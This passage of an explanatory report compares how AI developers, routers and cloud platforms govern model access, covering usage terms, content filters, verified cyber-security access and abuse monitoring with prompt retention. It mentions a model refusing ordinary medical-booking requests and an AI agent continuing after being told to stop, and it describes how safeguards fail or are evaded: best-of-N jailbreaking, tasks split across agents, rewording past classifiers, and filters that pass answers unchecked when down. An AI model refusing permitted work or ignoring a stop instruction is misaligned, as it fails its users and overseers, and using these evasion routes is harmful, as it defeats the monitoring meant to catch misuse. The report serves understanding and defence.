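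The clinic has to read the terms of every model it uses and decide whether they permit a medical chatbot. OpenRouter lists links to these terms but warns that some may be wrong, missing or out of date, and accepts no liability for errors. The clinic must also comply with the terms of the provider that runs the model. Unless it fixes the provider in advance, two identical questions sent a minute apart could fall under different companies' terms. A customer who tries a model in OpenRouter's "Stealth Program" accepts a separate licence, which apparently covers models such as Ox Alpha, whose developers stay anonymous.

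Some developers bar people in particular countries, or people acting for particular organisations, from using their models, and OpenRouter's customers promise not to get around these limits. OpenRouter tries to tell the model's provider which country each request came from but concedes that it cannot always do so accurately. A developer may therefore have a valid promise about location that it cannot check.

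OpenRouter forbids its customers to resell access to models, so a second router built on top of it would breach its terms. It also bans "red teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to break through a model's safeguards, unless the customer has asked in writing and received approval. OpenRouter decides case by case, often taking up to five business days. OpenAI's usage policy likewise prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". Without such rules, an attacker could claim to be a tester, but the rules also hinder careful customers. The clinic may check that its chatbot follows instructions in ordinary use, but it should ask permission before testing whether a determined patient could trick the model into setting a dose.

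### Checking compliance and cutting off access

These companies usually require customers to answer questions, and none has given itself a routine right to inspect its customers' customers. AWS can ask for information to verify compliance, including copies of the software that a customer's users run. OpenRouter can ask for certifications and notices, and may suspend a customer who fails to provide them. Under xAI's agreement, either side must notify the other of a suspected breach by an end user, and they then investigate together. These clauses depend on someone suspecting a problem, and the developer may have little information that would reveal one. For models on Bedrock, an archived version of AWS's terms in ConductAtlas lets AWS tell a developer about a customer's use of the developer's model, but that clause doesn't let AWS share the customer's content.

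A developer that sues a customer over a breach may recover little. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer who breaks the usage restrictions can owe OpenAI for both direct and indirect losses, but the total normally cannot exceed what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a deliberate offender could owe more. xAI did not cap liability for breaches of its use restrictions, but it excluded claims for indirect losses. In both cases, the developer's own loss may be small because misuse is likely to harm outsiders, such as the targets of a fraud. OpenAI's agreement separately requires the customer to cover what OpenAI has to pay outsiders for their claims.

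OpenAI also offers a financial incentive. It promises to defend customers of its programming interface against third-party claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses that protection if it or its end users disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant safety feature. This gives direct customers a reason to leave filters on, and perhaps to check that their own customers do the same. But the protection covers only OpenAI's customer, so a clinic that reaches the model through a router benefits only if the router's contract passes the protection on.

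Suspension is quicker than any of this and doesn't require a court. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI can ask a customer to suspend an end user's account, or suspend it directly if the customer is slow to act. This works when the end user has an account in OpenAI's own system, but a router's customers usually don't. OpenAI then has to either ask the router to remove the offender or suspend the router, which cuts off everyone who reaches OpenAI's models through it.

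OpenRouter's terms let it cut off a customer's access to a model merely because the developer asks, and it promises only to make commercially reasonable efforts to give advance notice. The customer must then resolve the matter with the developer, which may never have heard of the customer. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly, but the policy does not specify whether a router's customer can do so. The clinic could be without a chatbot for days while it looks for someone at OpenAI who can help, since OpenAI has no account for it.

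### Notice of changed terms

A developer's notice periods protect its direct customers better than anyone who reaches the model through them. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI must give at least thirty days' notice of changes that it considers material. It published the approval rule on October 21, thirty days before the rule took effect. Google gives thirty days' notice before it brings a generally available feature under its safety addendum. Anthropic offers emails about changes to its commercial terms and usage policy.

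OpenRouter likewise gives its customers thirty days' notice of material changes to its own terms, but it doesn't promise notice of changes to the developers' terms. A customer who keeps using a model accepts any change its developer makes to the terms, even without noticing it. The clinic could therefore break a new rule on the day the rule takes effect, without anyone having told it about the change.

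Software vendors extend the chain by linking to other companies' terms. Hyland's *Third Party* (2026) is a short page of additional AI terms that refers customers to AWS's service terms and to the separate terms for each model on Bedrock. A link always leads to the current text, which avoids the outdated copies illustrated earlier by Databricks' documentation. But customers' duties can change while Hyland's page stays the same, and a customer that saved a copy of the contract may have no record of what the linked terms required at the time.

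### When two policies disagree

Oxen.ai offers AI tools to its own customers, and its *AI Policy* lists the documents that apply to each model. Claude on Bedrock has eight, three from AWS and five from Anthropic. For a DeepSeek model, the developer's only document is an open-source licence, with no usage policy.

When a developer's terms differ from a cloud platform's, the customer can usually comply with both by following the stricter. If Anthropic permits a use and AWS forbids it, the customer cannot do it on Bedrock. Exceptions are also hard to obtain, because an organisation that persuades a developer to lift a restriction must still persuade the cloud platform, and perhaps the router, if they have similar rules.

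Contracts usually state which document prevails in a conflict, but companies rank the documents differently. OpenAI's 2025 agreement puts the order form first and the usage policies last, so a large customer could in principle negotiate an order form that overrides part of the policies. Google's addendum overrides the rest of the customer's agreement for Advanced AI. OpenRouter's terms govern its relationship with the customer, while the developer's terms govern use of the model to the extent the developer requires.

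These rankings can only settle conflicts between documents that bind the same parties. Suppose a router has promised the clinic that no company will store its patients' questions, and then sends them to a model that Google designates as Advanced AI. Google's addendum is between Google and the router, and the promise is between the router and the clinic, so both remain valid. The router has to stop using the model for the clinic or break its promise, and a patient's question may already be in Google's storage before anyone notices the conflict.

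### Resale without permission

All these clauses depend on the companies in the chain having real names and something to lose, but not all of them do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, disclosed an organised effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning through thousands of accounts, probably to help train another model. OpenAI had long prohibited the use of its outputs to build competing models, but this evidently did not deter the operators.

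According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI worked with other providers to stop accounts that had reached its models through their services. It also plans to give models that run on partners' systems the same protections as its own products, which implies that the protections had differed. American security agencies described a wider pattern in a joint advisory that month. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the companies it named had used developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, aggregators and unauthorised resellers, and switched automatically to another route when one blocked their traffic.

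The same operators also bought access directly, so this is not evidence that approved routers are especially risky. An unauthorised reseller that uses accounts in false names, however, has already broken its own contract, so it is unlikely to pass the developer's rules on to its buyers. Those buyers have made no commitments to the developer and may not know which model they are using. Tom's Hardware also describes a September report in which Anthropic accused one AI company of relaying almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of fraudulent accounts. If that is right, many people were using Claude without any agreement connecting them to Anthropic.

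OpenAI's approval rule will have the most effect on routers that want to stay in business under their own names. Covert resellers will not apply for approval, and some small customers may turn to them if approval is slow or expensive, though there is no evidence yet that this has happened. OpenAI's contract gave it the right to suspend the accounts used in the summer's campaign, but it had to find them first. Infobae reported that OpenAI stopped the campaign by suspending accounts, tightening registration checks, watching linked networks more closely and closing the technical gap that the operators had used.

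## Content filters on cloud platforms and permission to loosen them

A content filter acts earlier than an account suspension because it checks each request on arrival and each answer before it goes out, regardless of what the sender has agreed to. The three large cloud platforms differ in how strict their filters are by default and in who may loosen them.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft filters text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A classifier rates each prompt and answer as safe, low, medium or high severity in each of these four categories, and the default filter blocks anything rated medium or above. Microsoft also checks by default for jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its rules) and for answers that reproduce protected text or code.

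Microsoft's definition of "safe" in the self-harm category covers medical contexts and accidents, while "medium" covers requests for advice on how to harm oneself. The patient who asked the clinic's chatbot about taking two tablets should therefore get an answer, unless the classifier misclassifies her question as one about an overdose. Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. A patient who writes in Polish, which is not one of the eight, may be more likely to have her question misclassified.

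Any customer can change the threshold. A low threshold blocks the most content, and a high threshold blocks only the most severe. A table in Microsoft's current overview labels "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive, which contradicts the definitions in the same table. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, from February 2025, gave the correct order. A manager who relied on the newer labels could loosen the clinic's filter while trying to tighten it.

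Microsoft calls a named set of filter settings a *guardrail*. A customer can assign one guardrail to a model and another to an agent, which is software that lets the model act through other programs. The agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's. If a hospital's security team sets strict limits on a model and a colleague builds an agent with looser ones, the looser ones apply to the agent. According to Microsoft, a programmer can also add a line to a single request to choose a different guardrail for it.

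When the filter blocks a prompt, the application receives an error. When it blocks an answer, the application usually receives no text, only a code naming the content filter as the reason. An application that displays the answer as the model writes it may already have shown part of it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes and the answer comes back unfiltered with an error message attached, so software that ignores the message will treat the answer as checked.

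These filters cover the models that Microsoft itself sells on Foundry, except audio models such as Whisper. For models that customers pay for by the request, including other developers' models, Microsoft describes the same medium default for text and a stricter default for images. Filtering is not available for some types of model, so a customer who chooses an unusual model should check whether it has a filter.

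### Google's platform

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes four adjustable categories for the Gemini models: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. In each category, the filter gives an answer separate scores for the probability that it is harmful and the severity of the harm. A joking insult might score high on probability and low on severity, while an obscure hint about making a poison might do the opposite.

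Customers can set the adjustable filter to block answers that score low and above, medium and above, or only high. They can also turn it off, which has been the default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. A clinic that builds on a recent Gemini model and keeps the default settings therefore runs without this filter. Google's filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information still apply, and customers cannot turn them off.

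A threshold set in the web console applies only to the probability score, while one set through the programming interface normally applies to both scores. Another setting blocks nothing but still returns the scores, so that customers can apply their own rules. Google restricts that setting. Customers without access to it can stop the filter from blocking answers only by choosing "off", which is available to everyone but returns no scores.

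Google does not update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released, so a deployer's tests of the filter stay valid until the deployer changes models. If the filter blocks an answer, the application receives an empty answer and a code. Some codes identify the filter responsible, but others mean only "other" or "unspecified". Customers who want more protection can add Model Armor, a separate Google product that screens for attacks and leaks of sensitive data, according to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*.

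Google applies one check of its own to Anthropic's models. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a classifier checks the images in every request to Claude for suspected child abuse. It does not check Claude's answers. The classifier is separate from Anthropic's own filters, so a request with an image has to pass both companies' checks. When Google blocks a request this way, it returns the standard HTTP success code and gives the reason inside the message. An application that looks only for error codes would count the request as successful but find no answer in the response.

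### Amazon Bedrock

On Bedrock, the customer creates its own guardrail. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Each rating reflects the classifier's confidence that content belongs in a category, so an obvious but mild insult can get a high rating. In an example from AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, the classifier labels a single statement as hate with high confidence, violence with medium confidence and an insult with low confidence.

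On Bedrock, the customer sets a strength for each category, from none to high, and can choose different strengths for prompts and answers. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* lists "none" as an ordinary option. A higher strength blocks more, so "high" is the strictest setting. On Foundry, "high" is the loosest, so a company that copied its settings from one platform to the other would get roughly the opposite of what it wanted.

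The suggested filter strength in the AWS console is medium for the five kinds of harmful content and high for prompt attacks, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page from the cloud management software company Turbot. When a guardrail blocks something, the end user sees a message the customer has written. The clinic could use this message to give the nurse's telephone number, which would help a worried patient more than an apology. The filters don't check the reasoning that some models write before they answer, so an application that displays it could show material that the guardrail would have blocked in the answer.

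| | Microsoft Foundry | Gemini on Google's platform | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct |
| What the levels measure | Severity | Probability, usually with severity | Confidence |
| Starting point | Blocks medium and above | Off for recent models | Customer creates a guardrail; console suggests medium |
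| What any customer may do | Move the threshold | Move the threshold or turn the filter off | Set any strength, including none |
| What the application receives when the filter blocks an answer | Usually no text, and a content-filter code | No text, and a code | The customer's own message |

Customers who buy directly from OpenAI can get similar ratings but must act on them on their own. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free classifier with 13 categories, three of them for self-harm. If a customer requests the scores along with an answer, the model answers as usual, and the customer's software must then show or withhold the answer. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading this classifier, so a clinic that has chosen a cut-off score may need to adjust it later. A company that moves from OpenAI's own service to Foundry may find that a filter blocks requests its software used to handle.

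### A request has to pass every layer

An end user can get an answer to a request only if the model is willing to answer it and both the platform's filter and the deployer's own filter allow it. Usage policies narrow the permitted uses in the same way.

Each additional layer can only narrow what is allowed, so any party can forbid something but none can override another party's restriction. For example, a publisher that wants help with a violent scene in a crime novel might set its Foundry threshold to high. This works if only the filter was blocking the scene, but it has no effect if the model itself refuses to write it.

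The intersection rule is an approximation, because a model may answer a question one day and refuse a slightly different wording the next. It also doesn't describe how settings combine inside Foundry, where an agent's guardrail replaces the model's, so a customer can end up with the looser of the two. The rule applies only to checks that all run on the same request, so it doesn't cover a filter that is down.

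### How two filters combine

Suppose the clinic adds its own filter to the platform's. The platform's filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and misses 10% of harmful ones, while the clinic's wrongly blocks 3% and misses 20%. If the filters' errors are independent, a harmless request passes both with probability 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506, so together they block 4.94% of harmless requests. A harmful request gets through only if both filters miss it, which has probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%.

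The second filter cuts the share of harmful requests missed from 10% to 2% but more than doubles the number of harmless requests wrongly blocked. When harmful requests are rare, the extra wrong blocks can far outnumber the extra harmful requests caught. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the two filters together correctly block 98 and wrongly block about 4,935. Nearly all the blocked requests are harmless, which helps explain why customers ask for looser settings.

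Real filters' errors are probably correlated. Two classifiers trained on similar data may both miss a threat in a language that neither handles well, and both may flag the same innocent question about tablets. For filters with error rates *p* and *q*, the probability that both misclassify a request is *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1−*p*)*q*(1−*q*)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies this formula to the clinic's two filters.

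| Relation between the errors | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors never coincide | 5% | 0% |
| Independent | 4.94% | 2% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Errors coincide as much as possible | 3% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.3 nearly triples the harmful requests that get through but spares fewer than one in a hundred harmless requests from being blocked. In the worst case, the clinic's filter catches nothing that the platform's missed and only adds false alarms. A deployer adding a second filter should therefore look for one that makes different mistakes from the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate overall. Attackers worsen the problem by rewording a request until it passes, since wording that gets past one classifier may well get past another.

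### Refusals that remain after the filter is off

Turning off a platform's filter leaves the model's trained-in refusals in place. Google Cloud describes its filters as working independently of Gemini, and they give the model no feedback when they block an answer. Conversely, Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that further training can remove a model's own safeguards while the platform's controls stay in place.

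Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* lets students see refusals by both the filter and the model. Students first ask for help planning a getaway from a bank robbery, and the filter may return an error. They then ask for an offensive joke about Scotsmen. The filter may allow this request, but the model may still decline it.

It can be hard to tell whether a refusal comes from the platform's content filters or from the model itself. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained on Microsoft's support forum that a model kept refusing ordinary requests, including some about booking medical appointments, even though the violence and self-harm filters were already set to block only the most severe content. A Microsoft moderator suggested applying to have the filters turned off and trying an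 older model, because GPT-5.4 seemed more restrictive. Another forum member blamed a built-in safety layer that customers cannot adjust.

The same forum member later credited Mujtaba with a different solution, moving the model to another of Microsoft's data-centre regions. He suggested server load or a staggered safety update as the cause, but nobody confirmed either. Foundry's filter normally returns an error or a code, so the polite apology more likely came from the model. If so, Microsoft's permission to turn off the filter would not have helped.

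Deployers are more likely to find the cause if they record the codes and ratings that come with each answer. On Foundry, Microsoft can return a severity rating for each harm category and show whether the filter acted. However, a router may drop this information before it reaches the deployer, and the developer may also run a classifier that the cloud platform's ratings do not cover.

### Microsoft's approval for modified guardrails

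A customer needs Microsoft's approval to turn Foundry's harm filters partly or completely off, or to have them rate content without blocking it. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme. In Mujtaba's case, the moderator asked for an organisational email address and a justification. In February 2025, Microsoft said it was not possible to become a managed customer, so for a time a small company that did not already qualify could not get approval, whatever its reasons.

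The clinic probably has no Microsoft account team, especially if it buys through a router, while a large hospital chain with the same need may have one. They differ in their commercial relationship with Microsoft. Microsoft can learn something from that relationship about who they are, but little about how safe their chatbots would be.

The approval covers only Microsoft's filters, not the model's own refusals, OpenAI's usage policy or the filters on another cloud. A company that moves to Gemini on Google's platform doesn't need an equivalent approval, because the adjustable filter there is already off. Some OpenAI models are also sold on Bedrock, where the customer sets the strength of its own guardrail. Microsoft's approval process therefore limits what a determined company can do on Foundry more than what it can do overall.

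### Anthropic's programme for security work

Developers run their own verified-access schemes for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems, such as power grids and the networks that banks use for transfers, and allows up to 25 users.

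Anthropic decides on applications and reviews those for Specialized Access with the US government. Every applicant must prove its identity and describe its security work. Organisations must also provide their business registration number and confirm that they have certain protections, such as a second login step. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least two certified testers and a recent client reference or report. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions.

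The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons Anthropic may turn an organisation down, including the legal environment where the organisation works and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they may pass the capabilities on.

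A customer who uses Claude through Google's platform needs more than Anthropic's approval:

1. An administrator links the Google Cloud project to the organisation's account in Anthropic's verification portal, running a command there to prove control of the project.
2. After approval, the administrator turns on the right tier for that project.
3. Someone with authority to bind the organisation accepts Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum.
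4. The administrator turns on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

A Google Cloud setting called "advanced_ai_enabled" marks Opus and Sonnet models for use in the programme. Google Cloud applies the addendum to them only when that setting is on. Anthropic decides who qualifies, but Google can withhold the looser version from an approved customer that rejects Google's terms.

An approved customer can link further cloud accounts to the same Anthropic organisation without a new application, but has to turn on access for them. The approval does not cover the customer's other Anthropic organisations. Bedrock is the main exception among the clouds. The programme normally requires human review of warnings from automated checks, which Bedrock does not yet support, so for now only organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its data retention rules can use the programme there.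 An approved security team may therefore have looser safeguards on Google's platform but not on Bedrock, even with the same model.

The approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic keeps its protections against biological misuse, for example, in every tier, and still forbids extortion and attacks that cause physical damage. It also warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows.

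### Google's cyber-permissive Gemini

Google offers security teams a separate version of its model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Argon first went to selected defenders on October 1, 2026. Google Cloud still applies its usage policies to the permissive version and may log its use, so "guardrail-free" is an overstatement. Google has not explained whether it trained this version differently or only removed some filters around it.

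Google decides who gets access, through its Fairwind Program. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, announced the programme in September with more than 650 partners. Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose technology many others depend on. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also lists healthcare providers. Participants must allow only their internal security teams to have access and must use protections such as a second login step. Google has published much less than Anthropic about the evidence an applicant needs, so a rejected hospital would find it harder to know what to improve.

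Google is both the developer and the platform, so an approved customer does not need a second company's consent. The approval is of little use elsewhere, because it gives access to a Google model on Google's services, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not have to accept Google's judgement of a customer.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, includes the Blue and Red tiers described earlier. Before OpenAI approves a customer, the customer must fill in a form about its organisation and how it plans to use the models, and pass an identity check that includes a government-issued document. OpenAI admits that these checks will not prevent all misuse. The participant terms remove the usual cap on the customer's liability, so an approved firm that misuses its access, or lets someone else do so, could owe far more than the previous year's fees.

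Approval covers particular accounts, keys and users. For some models, the customer must also request looser treatment each time. OpenAI says that an approved Red customer using GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, must turn on Daybreak for a project and include a special setting in each request. A router that doesn't recognise the setting could drop it, and the approved tester would then get the ordinary refusals without knowing why.

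The participant terms allow for access through Bedrock, where OpenAI's separate agreement for Bedrock customers applies. The participant terms do not guarantee that approval of an OpenAI account automatically covers an AWS account, and it probably doesn't, because approval is tied to specific credentials. A Bedrock customer should ask OpenAI before relying on an earlier approval.

| Permission | Who decides | Evidence | Does it carry over to another platform? |
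|---|---|---|---|
| Modified guardrails | Microsoft | Managed customer or eligible programme; reasons for the request | No |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier | Identity, security controls and, for higher tiers, proof of testing work | Yes, to linked cloud accounts, with limits on Bedrock |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Google | Type of organisation and promises about staff access | Apparently not |
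| Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) | OpenAI | Application form, identity check and planned use | Terms cover Bedrock, but approval is tied to specific credentials |

### Passing the permission on to customers

An intermediary cannot freely share its approval with the organisations it serves. OpenAI forbids customers to share or sell this access without its written consent, and its government tier excludes resale and forwarding. Anthropic normally approves only work on an organisation's own systems. It classes products that let customers write their own prompts as "unconstrained" and doesn't yet accept applications for them. A router that bought loosened access to Claude and offered it to everyone would seem to be such a product.

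Customers of outside platforms that support Anthropic's programme can use a link from the platform to apply directly to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access there. Anthropic makes the decision even when another company handles requests to the model, but this depends on the platform being able to tell its customers apart.

If the clinic wanted a security test of its own network, it would probably do better to hire a specialist firm than to apply for Red Team Access. The firm would need approval for the tier and additional approval to do this work for customers. Its staff would run Claude and check the results, and the clinic would receive the report without using the loosened model.

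## Abuse monitoring and the storage of prompts

After approving a security firm, a developer still doesn't know how the firm's staff use the model. Content filters reveal little about this because they check each request separately. Abuse monitoring compares requests over days or weeks, so some company has to store them, and much of the argument in 2026 has been about which company should do so.

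### Misuse that shows only across many requests

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A person who saw the first thirty together would recognise the attack, but a system that stores no prompts has to assess each one on its own.

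Misuse is harder to detect when a project is split into innocent-looking tasks. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes an operation, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, against roughly 50 organisations. The attackers divided the tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Many individual tasks in such an operation could pass for an administrator's ordinary work.

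A stolen company access key poses a similar problem, because the requests come from a trusted account and look normal one at a time. A change in how the account is used reveals the theft, for instance when someone starts using a clinic's key to produce attack code at night. An AI agent can also cause trouble without any attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. Its later actions may be harmless in themselves and are wrong only because of the earlier instruction.

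A platform can store classifiers' ratings of prompts and answers and discard the text. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes this approach on Bedrock. AWS used the ratings to spot recurring violations without storing the text or letting anyone read it, and could pass the ratings on to the model's developer. This method can find a customer whose requests often look harmful, but it is much weaker against one whose requests all look harmless.

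### Who receives the requests

A developer that sells access directly receives every request on its own systems, but it may receive none when customers use its models through a cloud platform. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own data centres, where they do not connect to any service that OpenAI operates, and it does not make customers' prompts or the models' answers available to OpenAI. If OpenAI bans an attacker from its own service and the attacker starts again on Microsoft's Foundry platform, neither company has both the old and the new prompts to compare.

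With Claude on Foundry, by contrast, the customer pays through Azure and the model runs on Azure's machines, but according to Microsoft, Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. Amazon's customers can choose either arrangement. AWS keeps the stored prompts from Claude on Bedrock, while Anthropic handles those from a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS. A hospital choosing between these products on price or features could easily overlook that its choice also determines which company keeps its patients' questions.

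Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required that prompts to its most capable models be stored for 30 days, wherever customers use the models. These Covered Models, as Anthropic calls them, include Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as generally available. The existing rules still apply to other Claude models.

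### Bedrock's retention modes

Amazon has turned the question of storage into a setting with four ordered values. AWS's *Data retention* describes them, from least to most permissive:

1. *none*: AWS stores no prompts or answers.
2. *default*: the model's own storage policy applies. AWS may keep data to detect abuse, but the developer does not receive it.
3. *aws_review*: AWS may also let its staff read prompts and answers, for models whose developers require human review.
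4. *provider_data_share*: an older setting that gave AWS permission to pass content to the developer. AWS no longer does so, and the setting now has the same effect as aws_review.

A customer can choose a mode for a whole account, separately in each of Amazon's geographical regions, and for individual projects. A fifth value, *inherit*, leaves the choice to the next level. For each request, Bedrock proceeds as follows:

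1. If the project has a mode other than inherit, use that mode.
2. Otherwise, use the account's mode in that region, unless it is also inherit.
3. Otherwise, use the model's default.
4. Compare the result, the *effective mode*, with the list of modes the model allows. If it is not on the list, refuse the request.
5. If the request goes ahead, store only what the model requires, even if the customer has permitted more.

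Suppose a hospital group sets its account to `none`, sets its research project to `aws_review`, and leaves its patient chatbot project on `inherit`. Fable 5.2 allows only `aws_review` and `provider_data_share`, while the less capable Opus 4.8 allows all four modes.

| Project | Project's mode | Account's mode | Effective mode | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | aws_review | none | aws_review | Runs; AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days | Runs; AWS keeps nothing |
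| Patient chatbot | inherit | none | none | Refuses the request | Runs; AWS keeps nothing |

The settings do not always work as the hospital's programmers might expect. Projects exist at only one of Bedrock's two service addresses. If the research team's software uses the other address, the account's mode applies and the team's requests to Fable fail. Setting the account to "none" in one region has no effect in another, where each model's default applies until somebody changes it. Adding "store=false" to a request prevents the customer from retrieving the text later, but with some models AWS still keeps it for safety review. If the customer lets AWS process requests in other regions, AWS stores the text in the region where it processed the request.

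Administrators can enforce a choice centrally. One example policy from AWS stops everyone in an organisation from selecting any mode except "none". Another permits storage but forbids the two modes that allow human review, which makes Fable unavailable.

Customers can therefore always refuse storage, but they may lose access to the model. AWS can exempt an account from a model's storage requirement by adding `none` to the modes that the model allows for that account. AWS decides on exemptions together with the developer, and for Claude it grants them only to customers eligible for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

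Storage requirements also differ between developers on Bedrock. According to the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what a classifier has flagged. For OpenAI's models, except the open-weight ones, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. Suppose an attacker splits a project into 40 requests, and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of flagging each one. If the attacker used Fable, AWS would store all 40. If the attacker used one of the OpenAI models covered by this rule, AWS would store two on average, with a 13% chance of storing none. Storing only flagged traffic protects far more private text, but it discards most of the evidence of a split project.

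### Google's three tiers

Google's rules depend on the model and sometimes on the customer's contract. For ordinary Gemini models, Google Cloud runs automated classifiers and may log a customer's prompts if it finds suspicious activity. It can keep them for up to 90 days, longer than in the other two tiers, but most customers' prompts should never enter the log. Customers who have negotiated a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. The clinic would probably accept Google's standard online terms, which don't include this default exemption.

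The second tier, *Google Frontier Models*, currently contains only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), which is for approved security teams. Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but it stores them inside the customer's own environment. Its software analyses usage patterns and turns the text into "anonymized shingles". In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping runs of words that let a program recognise near-copies of a text without comparing whole documents. Under a Master Agreement, no person at Google reviews these logs. Google therefore relies heavily on its initial vetting of large customers when it gives them a model with deliberately looser safeguards.

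*Advanced AI*, the tier for other developers' most capable models, has the strictest rules. Google stores every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and its employees may read those that automated tools flag. The tier covers Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. It also covers newer Claude Opus and Sonnet models when customers use them in Anthropic's security programme.

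Google Cloud reduced the storage limit in its Advanced AI Safety Addendum from sixty days in the May version to thirty days in the July 30 version, which matches its documentation. Unlike the May version, the July version lets Google agree to exceptions in writing. A project can now be exempt from the addendum if the model's developer offers zero data retention and approves the project. The addendum still allows Google to store the text outside the customer's account, and customers cannot use their own encryption keys to protect the logs in any of the three tiers.

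### Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring

For the models that Microsoft sells itself, including OpenAI's, algorithms first look for signs of repeated abuse. If they find any, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. By default, an AI model reviews the sample without storing it, and employees review it if necessary. Microsoft stores the text for human review in the geographical area the customer chose. Each employee needs a manager's approval to open it, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there.

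Microsoft's current privacy page gives no storage period. In February 2025, a Microsoft employee said in Microsoft Q&A's *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (2025) that the period was up to 30 days, but that answer is too old to establish the current period.

A customer can apply for *modified abuse monitoring*, which ends the storage and the human review. The eligibility rule is the same as for turning off content filters, though Microsoft warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria. Automated review can continue as each request arrives, and if it finds severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

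An approved customer can check that the change has taken effect by looking at the technical description of its Foundry resource. An entry called "ContentLogging" should have the value "false". If the entry is missing, storage is still on.

None of this applies to Claude on Foundry, where Anthropic's storage rules apply per Azure subscription. An organisation with zero data retention must open a separate subscription to use a Covered Model, unless Anthropic has exempted it.

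| Platform and models | What the platform keeps | Longest normal storage | Whose staff may read it | Who may opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Fable | All prompts and answers | 30 days | AWS, if flagged | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| Bedrock: OpenAI's models, except open-weight ones | Flagged traffic | 30 days | AWS describes only automated analysis | Eligible customers, on request |
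| Google: ordinary Gemini | Prompts under investigation | 90 days | Google | Master Agreement customers, exempt by default |
| Google: Frontier Models | Prompts and answers, in the customer's environment | 30 days | Google, if flagged and the customer is on online terms | Master Agreement customers, from human review only |
| Google: Advanced AI | All prompts and answers | 30 days | Google, if flagged | Projects that the developer approves |
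| Microsoft: models it sells itself | Samples of suspicious traffic | No current figure | Microsoft | Managed customers and eligible programmes, on approval |

### Whether Anthropic receives prompts from the clouds

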